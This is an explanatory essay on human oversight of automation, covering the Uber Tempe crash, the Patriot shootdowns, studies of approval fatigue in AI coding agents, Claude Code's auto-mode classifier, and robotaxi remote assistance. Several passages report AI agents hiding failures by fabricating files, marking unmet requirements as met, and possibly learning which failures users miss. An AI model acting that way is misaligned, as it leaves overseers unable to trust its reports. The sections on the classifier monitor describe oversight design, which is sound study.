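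Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). More automation improved performance and reduced workload as long as it worked, but when it failed, people performed worse and had less situation awareness. The harm was most likely once automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions, the second and third of the four functions that Parasuraman and colleagues rate separately.

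The same analysis therefore contains evidence for more automation, since the routine gains can outweigh the losses if failures are rare and mild. The losses may also be smaller among professionals. In a 2020 study of licensed operators in realistic simulators of nuclear control rooms, Jamieson and Skraaning did not find the trade-off that the laboratory experiments predict. Trained crews have procedures, colleagues and years of knowledge about the plant, which laboratory volunteers lack. The out-of-the-loop problem is a well-supported risk, but its size depends on who is watching and what else they have to do.

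### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to supervise the system. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's sensor data and cameras.

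| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph (71 km/h) | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Still looking down; no alert |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, registers an unknown, stationary object | Still looking down; no alert |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between vehicle and unknown object | Still looking down; no alert |
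| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, and shortly afterwards predicts that it will travel along the next lane | Still looking down; no alert |
| 1.5 | Registers an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it | Still looking down; no alert |
| 1.2 | Recognises a bicycle in the car's path and an emergency; holds back braking for one second | No alert |
| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up at the road |
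| 0.2 | Plans a gradual slowdown | First alert sounds |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator steers | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | | Car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h) |
| 0.7 after | | Brakes |

The software tracked Herzberg for more than five seconds without detecting that she was crossing. Its design did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it no longer used her earlier positions to predict her path, so it repeatedly treated her as a new object even though she was moving steadily across the road.

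The car then behaved as designed. When a situation called for braking harder than 7 m/s², or for a very abrupt increase in braking, Uber's software treated it as an emergency and suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took control. Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, the car would brake to the permitted limit if doing so could still prevent a collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gently, because the design did not include hard braking merely to make a collision less severe. Uber relied on the operator in those cases but gave her no signal when the suppression began.

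The time condition shows how little the operator could do by then. Stopping from 45 mph at 7 m/s² takes about 29 metres, which a car covers in 1.4 seconds at that speed, so hard braking had to begin at least 1.4 seconds before impact. The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, and the operator looked up at about 1 second. Braking at either point could have slowed the car but not stopped it in time. If the car had decelerated at 7 m/s² from the moment the software recognised the emergency, it would have hit Herzberg at roughly 18 mph rather than 39.

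The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to react. The road had street lighting, and investigators who visited at the same hour found visibility considerably better than the video suggests. But the operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, and did so 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and prosecutors later charged her.

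The investigators also described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works. Uber's test cars had covered this route about 50,000 times, and she had completed it 73 times in automated mode. Uber required operators to keep their hands hovering above the wheel and a foot above the brake. It could check the cabin videos afterwards but rarely did. Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune (2019). The NTSB counted Uber's poor oversight of operators and its lack of measures against complacency among the contributing causes.

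More automation might have saved Herzberg. The Volvo had factory-installed collision warning and emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The factory system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. Even if the driver had not responded, the car would have avoided Herzberg in 17 of the 20 simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own system and assumed ideal sensors, so the exact numbers deserve some caution. Still, automatic braking was suited to a hazard that left so little time for a person to react.

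After the crash, Uber made the Volvo functions available during automated driving, brought back a second operator and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. Its revised software keeps an object's history when the object's classification changes. Fortune reports that Uber told the NTSB the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

### The Patriot shootdowns

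Unlike the operator in Tempe, who was not looking, crews of the Patriot air defence system in the 2003 Iraq war were paying attention, and they still failed to stop their weapons from destroying two friendly aircraft. In automatic mode, the Patriot fires unless a person intervenes. Nahavandi's description, in which a person confirms each shot, applies only to another mode.

On 23 March a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and had received no reply to its identification signal. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but their training had neglected how to recognise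 false alarms. The board thought that if the Patriot crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

A minute is a long time compared with the motorway example, and the crew used it to make a decision, but they lacked independent information. The display showed a missile approaching their own position, and a real one might have killed them if they had waited. Understanding, the second step in the time condition, depended on the same system they had to check.

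On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. According to *Army of None* (2018), by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, and a commander ordered the launchers to be made ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready. The people involved could in principle have stopped the launch, but they had only seconds to do so and did not realise that their order would cause it.

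A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot had operated largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust the software. It recommended more operator involvement. That is reasonable for aircraft, which leave some time for checking, but harder to achieve against ballistic missiles, whose speed is the reason the automatic mode exists. A crew that expects both has to identify the threat before it knows how long it can wait.

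### Does overseeing AI agents erode the ability to oversee them?

An AI agent that asks for permission can wait all night for an answer, so its user does not have to react within seconds, as a driver might. She runs short of time when the agent keeps working while she watches. If it takes two steps a minute and each step takes a minute to check properly, every hour it runs leaves her with another hour of checking to do.

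Mitchell and colleagues argue that there is a more basic problem than speed: "oversight degrades the overseer". They present this as Bainbridge's irony in a new setting. An agent's user has to pursue her own goal while supervising the agent, which means judging each step as an expert, remembering the plan and anticipating side effects. The information she needs is scattered over plans, tool calls and explanations that may not reflect what drove the agent. Under that load people fall back on quick judgements, and repeated requests for approval can wear them down until they approve without paying close attention. They also do less of the work themselves, so they lose practice in the skills they need to spot a mistake.

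They add that the decline could reinforce itself, because developers often train and evaluate AI systems using people's reactions. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which make careful checking even less likely. A model might also learn which failures users tend to miss.

The evidence for these steps varies in strength, and some of it concerns agents. Experienced developers who supervised coding agents trusted the agent's plan to match what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Developers also report feeling distant from the code they have to review and finding supervision dull. Other researchers have observed agents hiding failures, for example by fabricating files. These findings show that supervision is difficult and often shallow, but not that the same people were better at it before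 they started using agents.

Mitchell and colleagues rely mostly on research in neighbouring subjects as evidence of the decline. They cite studies that found weaker critical thinking and loss of skill with sustained AI use, and early evidence of lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Writing an essay differs from supervising a series of actions, and lower connectivity doesn't show that people miss more errors. The claim that skills fade and awareness drops during long monitoring comes from older research on automation. The feedback loop through training is a hypothesis, supported by the finding that users prefer models that flatter them. Researchers could test the decline directly by following people who supervise agents for months, planting errors in the agents' work at intervals and counting how many the supervisors catch.

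Planted errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, are in fact among the remedies they propose. An organisation can use a missed canary as a signal that the reviewer needs a break, a different task or retraining. Their other proposals divide between the developers of agents and the organisations that use them:

- Developers can make the user record her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation, so that it does not anchor her judgement. They can also group related changes for a single review and let software check what needs no judgement.
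- Organisations can have staff regularly do the work without AI, schedule breaks and rotate tasks. They can also make sure that the reviewer does not benefit from approving, and drop targets that reward sheer output.

Several of these measures, such as breaks and planted errors, do not depend on a tired person noticing that she is tired. However, timing how long people take over each review is a form of workplace surveillance, and managers could use the data to judge performance. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge both this problem and early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce their overreliance.

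The first of three alternative views that Mitchell and colleagues answer is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a person only has to evaluate a search engine's results, but has to authorise an agent's actions while a plan unfolds. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. The tasks do differ, but this does not establish that people will fail to adapt, and the nuclear operators who showed no trade-off suggest that training and experience can help.

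The second view is that people need better tools, such as clearer explanations and logs. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree and include some of these tools in their own proposals. But explanations can be wrong. The Patriot crews' interface clearly displayed the system's conclusion, which was false. People also seldom read explanations closely, and no interface removes the fatigue of a long session or gives reviewers expertise they lack.

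Supporters of the third view expect that better-aligned AI, meaning AI whose behaviour matches what people want, will make vigilant oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues object that this assumes progress nobody has yet demonstrated, and that flexible systems serving users with conflicting needs will always fail sometimes. They add that training on approvals from inattentive people can reinforce the behaviour that oversight should catch. More reliable agents would let fewer errors reach users, but by Bainbridge's reasoning they would also give users less practice in dealing with the errors that remain.

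## Does approving each action give a person control?

An agent with permission prompts waits for an answer, so its user can take her time over each request. The control the prompts give her depends on which actions the agent asks about and how carefully she reads the requests.

### How a permission prompt works

The language model in a coding agent only produces text. To delete a folder, for example, it writes the name of a tool and the command the tool should run. A surrounding program reads this text and checks the proposed action against a set of rules. The program carries out the action at once if a rule allows it and refuses if a rule forbids it. If no rule applies, the program pauses and shows the user the command. If she approves, the program runs the command and passes the result to the model, which produces the next step. If she refuses, the program passes the refusal to the model,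 which has to continue some other way.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users to approve actions by default until the company began to change the default in August 2026. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents the safety features of deployed agents, Claude Code needed the user's permission to run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), edit files, and read files outside the folder where it started.

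Users can also give permission in advance by clicking "don't ask again", writing a rule that allows a type of command, or switching the prompts off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Many of these rules allowed any script in a language such as Python. A Python script can delete files or send data elsewhere, so a rule like that allows almost everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

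### How carefully people read the prompts

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a subsequent survey of 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skimmed them and 21 per cent said they approved them by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think the true share is probably higher. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

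However, about three quarters of the respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64 per cent said they did so when a request was unexpected.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they did this for seven types of action. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Reviewing the code cannot make up for careless approval, because an agent that reads a password file or sends data to an outside server may leave no trace in the code it delivers.

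Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Seventy per cent of them often did so for at least one type of action, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of no such problem. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to check the remaining approval requests less closely.

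Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve several kinds of sensitive action without checking them, including destructive commands and access to secrets. The survey cannot show whether inspecting diffs made these developers more careful or whether they inspected diffs because they were already careful. Both surveys also rely on self-reports, and neither sample is representative of developers in general.

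### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To measure behaviour directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for what they knew was a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and answered permission prompts as they went. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research firm recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation was about.

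Testers refused only 143 of the commands, or 13.6 per cent. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier, a separate AI model that labels each proposed action as acceptable or not, replaces the human approver. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 937 of the commands, or 89 per cent, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only 6 that the classifier had allowed.

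| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In this setting, human review added almost nothing to the automated check. Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have blocked 943 commands, 6 more than requiring the classifier's approval alone.

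Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, in which repeated prompts wear down attention. But unless the dangerous prompt was timed at random, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may just have been the ones who clicked fastest.

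There are good reasons for caution about the 13.6 per cent figure. Anthropic published it in the announcement that made auto mode the default, so the company had an interest in manual approval doing badly. The testers were working on code that was not theirs, and someone paid to finish a session has less reason to read a command than a developer who might lose a month of her own work. Because the harm was staged, the experiment does not measure how often a real agent proposes a harmful command. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated tend to be more careful than usual, which probably improved the result for manual approval.

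A catch rate also needs to be read with a false-alarm rate, because a reviewer who refuses everything catches every dangerous command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes an earlier version, reports that the classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 actions from the company's own employees. If that rate still holds, the classifier's 89 per cent catch rate did not come from blocking indiscriminately.

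Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), the nearest thing to an independent replication, found that people did much better. Participants supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had authorised. Those who were asked to approve each action individually refused about 60 per cent of these seven. But the series was short and more than a third of the actions were bad, whereas Anthropic's testers met one bad command in a long series of ordinary ones, which is closer to a programmer's working day. The two experiments suggest that people can recognise many bad requests when these are common and the series is short, and that 13.6 per cent is not a fixed human limit.

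In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found that an earlier version of the classifier missed dangerous actions far more often on deliberately ambiguous tasks than Anthropic had reported for ordinary use. The developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant prompts do not produce safe behaviour, but points out that the classifier still let through 11 per cent of the commands. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode resists prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

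Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded how severe any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Unlike the experiment, these sessions involved real projects. However, users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval because their work was riskier.

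### What an approval rate can show

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. The company takes this as a sign that many users click without reading. The experiment makes that plausible, but the approval rate alone is weak evidence for it. If 97 per cent of requests are safe, a reviewer who approves every safe request and refuses every dangerous one will also approve 97 per cent.

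Suppose that 2 of 1,000 approval prompts are for dangerous commands. One developer refuses both, along with 28 harmless commands that she finds clumsy. Another refuses 30 harmless commands and approves both dangerous ones. Both developers have an approval rate of 97 per cent, so the rate doesn't show whether a developer caught the dangerous commands.

The catch rate is more informative. The average number of dangerous commands that pass is 2 × (1 − catch rate), or about 1.73 at a catch rate of 13.6 per cent. The last column of the table gives the chance that at least one passes, assuming that catching one command does not affect the chance of catching the other.

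| Reviewer | Catch rate | Dangerous commands that pass, out of 2 | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 1.90 | over 99% |
| Anthropic's testers, all | 13.6% | 1.73 | 98% |
| Anthropic's testers, early in a session | 17% | 1.66 | 97% |
| Yan's participants, approving each action | 59.7% | 0.81 | 64% |
| Classifier | 89% | 0.22 | 21% |

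If the experiment carries over to real work, the first row would best describe someone who answered all 1,000 prompts in one sitting, because 95 per cent of them would come after the fiftieth. The classifier would do much better but would still let through about one dangerous command in every 4,500 prompts. The rate of 2 dangerous commands in 1,000 prompts is invented for the example. If dangerous commands were ten times rarer, every number in the third column would be a tenth as large, but the ratios between the reviewers would stay the same.

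### Plans, interruptions and questions

Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval before starting work, according to Anthropic, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. Plans come up less often than commands, and users can compare a plan with what they wanted without knowing what each command does.

However, people often reject a plan because it doesn't suit their taste or takes the wrong direction, so the 39 per cent does not measure how many dangerous plans they catch. Developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues gave similar reasons for stepping in while an agent was working. About 65 per cent did so because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51 per cent because it had changed more than they had asked for. Only 34 per cent mentioned a risky or destructive command. People seem to supervise the purpose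 of the work more readily than its individual steps, so they can miss errors like the shop agent's use of two months instead of two years.

Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined millions of interactions with the company's models. New users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users interrupted more often too, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent among people with about ten sessions. A turn is the agent's work from the user's message until the agent stops.

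Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action in advance and seldom need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. As users gain experience, they move from being in the loop to being on the loop. This could be a sensible use of attention, but it also exposes them to the out-of-the-loop problem.

The rise in interruptions does not show which of these happens. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. People who stay for 750 sessions also probably differed from the start from those who gave up after ten. Users' reasons for interrupting are mostly unrelated to danger. The most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). An interruption rate also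 does not measure how many harmful actions finished before anybody noticed.

The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and the gap widened as tasks became more complex. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It offered the user a choice between approaches in 35 per cent of its stops and requested approval or confirmation before an action in 11 per cent. Anthropic cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

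In this part of the study, Claude, the model inside Claude Code, judged how complex each task was and why the agent had stopped or the user had interrupted. Anthropic's researchers could not read the underlying conversations, to protect users' privacy, but they checked the method against internal data where they could. The comparison of questions with interruptions therefore relies partly on Claude's judgement of its own sessions.

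### Would people do better with more time and better displays?

A simple remedy for approval fatigue might be to ask people less often and show them more. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested part of it in three studies with 12 participants each, all employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, in which an agent operates a web browser. Users can edit the agent's plan, take over the browser, approve irreversible actions and read a record of every step.

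In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time, using whatever controls they liked. They had to add a pizza to an online shopping cart, collect all the tuna appetisers from a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Excluding runs that failed for technical reasons or lack of time, person and agent together got the pizza wrong in 1 of 9 attempts, the recipes in 5 of 10 and the aquarium in 10 of 12. For six participants in the aquarium task, the agent failed to find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of them noticed, but none of those three reached the right answer.

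For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter displays of what the agent had done: a flowchart of its steps, a text with links to the evidence, and a specification that listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants judged whether the agent's answer was correct after it had finished its work. They recognised wrong answers 39 per cent of the time with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the linked text and 65 per cent with the specification. Each display came with its own tasks, so some of the difference may be due to how hard the questions were.

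The participants' explanations help account for the weak result with the flowchart. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A sensible sequence of steps can still contain a badly executed one, which a summary tends to hide. A full list of actions contains the error, but participants found such lists exhausting to read.

The third study combined the specification with the full record in a new interface and compared it with the original display. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with each interface, and half of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy rose from 72.9 to 77.1 per cent, or 2 more correct judgements out of 48. The reported averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers.

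Participants correctly identified wrong answers faster with the new interface, taking an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. But it also made them more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, raising their average confidence from 3.6 to 4.8 on a scale of 1 to 7. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green check marks beside the requirements may have contributed, since a mark appeared whenever the agent recorded that it had met a requirement, even if it had not.

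The third study had too few participants to rule out a moderate improvement in accuracy. It also had people check answers after the work was finished, whereas a permission prompt comes before an action. Still, the participants had about five minutes for each answer, could use a browser freely and had only one thing to check at a time. Approving a command in the middle of a project is harder, so clearer displays alone are unlikely to make people review each action carefully.

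### Who decides when a classifier replaces the prompt?

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026. By November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the unofficial *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Users can still choose manual approval, and an organisation's administrators can set a different default or disable auto mode.

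Anthropic says the agent can take actions that cannot change anything, such as reading and searching files, without a check. The agent can also edit files inside the project without one, because developers can review and undo those edits with version control, which keeps earlier versions. The classifier checks shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere on the computer. It receives the user's messages and the proposed actions but none of the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot influence it with a persuasive justification.

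The classifier follows written instructions that are partly fixed and partly adjustable. Anthropic writes the fixed part, which covers how to work out what a command really does and how to interpret the user's consent. Users and organisations can adjust which systems count as trusted, which kinds of action to block and which exceptions to allow. Anthropic supplies defaults for all of these, including more than twenty blocking rules. These rules use several of the criteria that designers use to place checkpoints, such as whether an action is irreversible or outside the task.

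An example from Anthropic shows how much depends on the fixed part of the classifier's instructions. A user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work in a code repository. The agent finds matching branches on the shared server and tries to delete them. The classifier should block this, because the request was vague and she may have meant only the copies on her own machine. With a permission prompt, she would have approved or refused the deletion herself. In auto mode, the classifier infers what she meant from her earlier words, using Anthropic's instructions on what counts as consent.

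When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If the agent is running without an interface for asking the user, Claude Code ends the run instead. The classifier should never approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation. A user who wants one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

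Fewer requests could make each one more worth reading. In the example with 2 dangerous commands among 1,000, a classifier that catches 89 per cent of dangerous commands and wrongly flags 0.4 per cent of safe ones would block about six actions, about two of them dangerous. If a person reviewed only those, roughly one in three would be dangerous, compared with one in 500 under manual approval. But she would never see the dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves.

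Among the first 94 participants in Yan's experiment, people who set their own rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action. They set four rules before the simulated day began, and Salerno and colleagues report that they mostly chose "ask", which sent the decision back to a prompt. They approved two thirds of the overreaching actions that reached them as prompts. This does not show that writing rules made anyone more lenient, because the rules affected which actions became prompts.

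Willison prefers to run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could cause harm. Like the shop owner's cap on deletions, this limit works even if nobody recognises a dangerous command.

In auto mode, no person decides on most individual actions. Anthropic decides in advance how the classifier interprets commands and consent, and administrators or users can change some rules. The classifier applies the rules to each case, sometimes wrongly. A user who has never opened the settings still chooses the task, can interrupt the work and answers requests for approval, but Anthropic's rules largely determine which requests she sees.

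## Who is driving when a robotaxi asks for help?

Sometimes a robotaxi's software cannot interpret a scene with confidence, such as an unusual road closure or a stopped bus with its lights flashing. No passenger has to take over, so the car sends a request to a person in an operations centre. In remote assistance, that person only advises the vehicle, while in remote driving, she steers, brakes or accelerates it herself.

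The public knew little about this work until February 2026, when US senator Edward Markey sent questions about it to seven companies. The replies, which his office published together, are Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), written on behalf of the driverless lorry company Aurora, and letters from May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. The companies were describing their own systems to a critic, and they explain how the systems should work more fully than how well they work in practice.

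### A request, step by step

The details differ between companies, but a request for remote assistance usually goes like this:

1. The software detects something ambiguous. Motional's vehicles typically stop or slow to a crawl before asking. Waymo's may ask even when the software could proceed with confidence.
2. The vehicle sends views from its cameras and sensors, with a question or a proposed plan.
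3. The company's system assigns the request to a free agent. At Waymo, she must hold a certificate for that type of request.
4. The agent answers. She may identify an object, approve the plan or suggest another path, such as two lane changes in a row to get around a blocked pick-up area.
5. The vehicle's software compares the answer with what its sensors show at that moment, and then follows the advice, delays it or rejects it.
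6. The agent goes back to the pool and waits for a request from another vehicle. If nobody can resolve the problem remotely, Motional leaves the vehicle stopped and may send staff to it.

Waymo's letter describes a case in which step 5 worked. An agent suggested a route, but the car held back because it had detected a cyclist about to cross that path. Waymo says agents answer requests in "a matter of seconds" on average. The software keeps driving in the meantime, and in the vast majority of cases it resolves the question before the agent replies.

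The agent is therefore in the loop for a decision only if the car waits for her answer, as when a stopped car will not move until she responds. She is not in the loop when a Waymo car settles the question without waiting. May Mobility's system comes closest to a permission prompt, because its staff approve driving choices that would take the vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour.

Waymo's agents are not on the loop either. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that they respond only to requests and do not continuously monitor any vehicle. This lets a small staff serve a large fleet, but the staff cannot correct a mistake if the software is confident and does not request help. An AI agent that asks for help only when it is uncertain has the same weakness.

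Some of the work has little to do with driving. Waymo's agents check whether a car is empty or dirty, and they try to wake sleeping passengers. If a passenger does not respond, the agents may have to call emergency services. The Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026) reports that Austin recorded 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months there.

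### When the person does drive

Of the seven companies, only Tesla told Markey that its staff may take direct control of a car. Tesla describes this as a last resort for moving a vehicle out of a compromising position without waiting for someone to reach it. An operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph (3 km/h) or less, and the system then limits the car to 10 mph (16 km/h). The system also checks the quality of the connection before it accepts commands.

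Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool that comes close to it. If a car has stopped in a traffic lane beside the hard shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent in the United States can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

By autumn 2026 Tesla had reported five crashes in which a remote operator was driving. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes the first three, and UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* adds two from August.

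| Date | City | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | A metal fence, after mounting the kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026 | Austin | A construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026 | Houston | A hidden tree stump | 2 mph |
| August 2026 | Dallas | A parked SUV, while passing between it and a concrete mixer | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026 | Austin | A dumpster in an alley | 1 mph |

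On 24 November, the total was still five out of 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter post critical of Tesla. Motorhead found no crash under remote driving in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, as expected, since both companies say their staff do not drive the cars.

These crashes do not show how often remote driving goes wrong, because Tesla has not published the number of remote interventions. Interventions that went well do not appear in crash reports, which is why, as Electrek remarks, every one that does appear ended in a collision. Five crashes would be alarming in fifty interventions, but in fifty thousand they might compare well with what happens when staff drive to a stuck car and move it by hand. Operators also tend to take over where the software has already failed, so their record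 would probably look worse than that of ordinary driving even if they were skilled.

Until May 2026, Tesla withheld the written accounts in its reports to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which made it harder to find out who was driving. According to Motorhead, all five reports list Tesla's automated system as engaged, but in two of them only the written account shows that a person had control.

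### How the seven companies compare

The table combines the companies' letters with their later answers to Senator Edward J. Markey's staff, which his office reported in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The delays cover only one-way signal transmission.

| Company | Can staff drive remotely? | Where the staff are | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given |
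| May Mobility | No | Michigan | 100–140 ms; worst case 500 ms |
| Motional | No | Nevada | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | No | United States | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Yes, as a last resort, up to 10 mph | Texas and California | Not given |
| Waymo | No, apart from the 2 mph tool | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Median 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | No | United States | Worst case 333 ms |

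The figures are not fully comparable because some are medians and others are worst cases. Motional's vehicles also typically had a person on board to supervise, so a slow link was less serious.

Aurora declined to give a figure for its delay, saying that a late answer should not affect safety because a lorry that gets no response to its request carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the motorway. The other companies make similar claims about a lost connection.

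Waymo gave the most detail about staffing. In February 2026 it had about 70 agents on duty at any time for about 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. About half of its agents work in the Philippines, and Waymo is the only one of the seven with remote staff overseas. The agents there hold Philippine driving licences and learn US road rules, while a team in the United States deals with collisions and other complex events.

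Markey, a Democrat, and Buddy Carter, a Republican representative, both objected to these overseas staff. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Carter asked the Transportation Department to investigate them. Markey's office argues that distance makes communication slower and less reliable. Waymo replies that the route through the network matters more than distance, and says its two US sites have the same delay despite being over 1,000 miles apart. But connections from abroad add 100 milliseconds, by Waymo's own figures. How much that matters depends on what the person is doing for the car.

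### What a delay costs

Take Motional's figures and assume that the agent needs 1.5 seconds to understand the picture and respond:

0.30 s to the agent + 1.50 s to respond + 0.08 s back = 1.88 s

A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) covers about 56 metres in that time. The signal delay accounts for only 11 of those metres, and the person's response time accounts for the other 45.

In the earlier motorway example, a driver had about 2.9 seconds to start braking for a stationary lorry 150 metres ahead, so 1.88 seconds would be quick enough. But that figure assumes a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, which is optimistic for someone who has not been watching the car. Drivers in Zhang and colleagues' collection averaged 2.72 seconds. With the signal delay added, the total is 3.10 seconds, and the car hits the lorry. The remote agent would take even longer, because she first has to receive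 the request and make sense of an unfamiliar scene.

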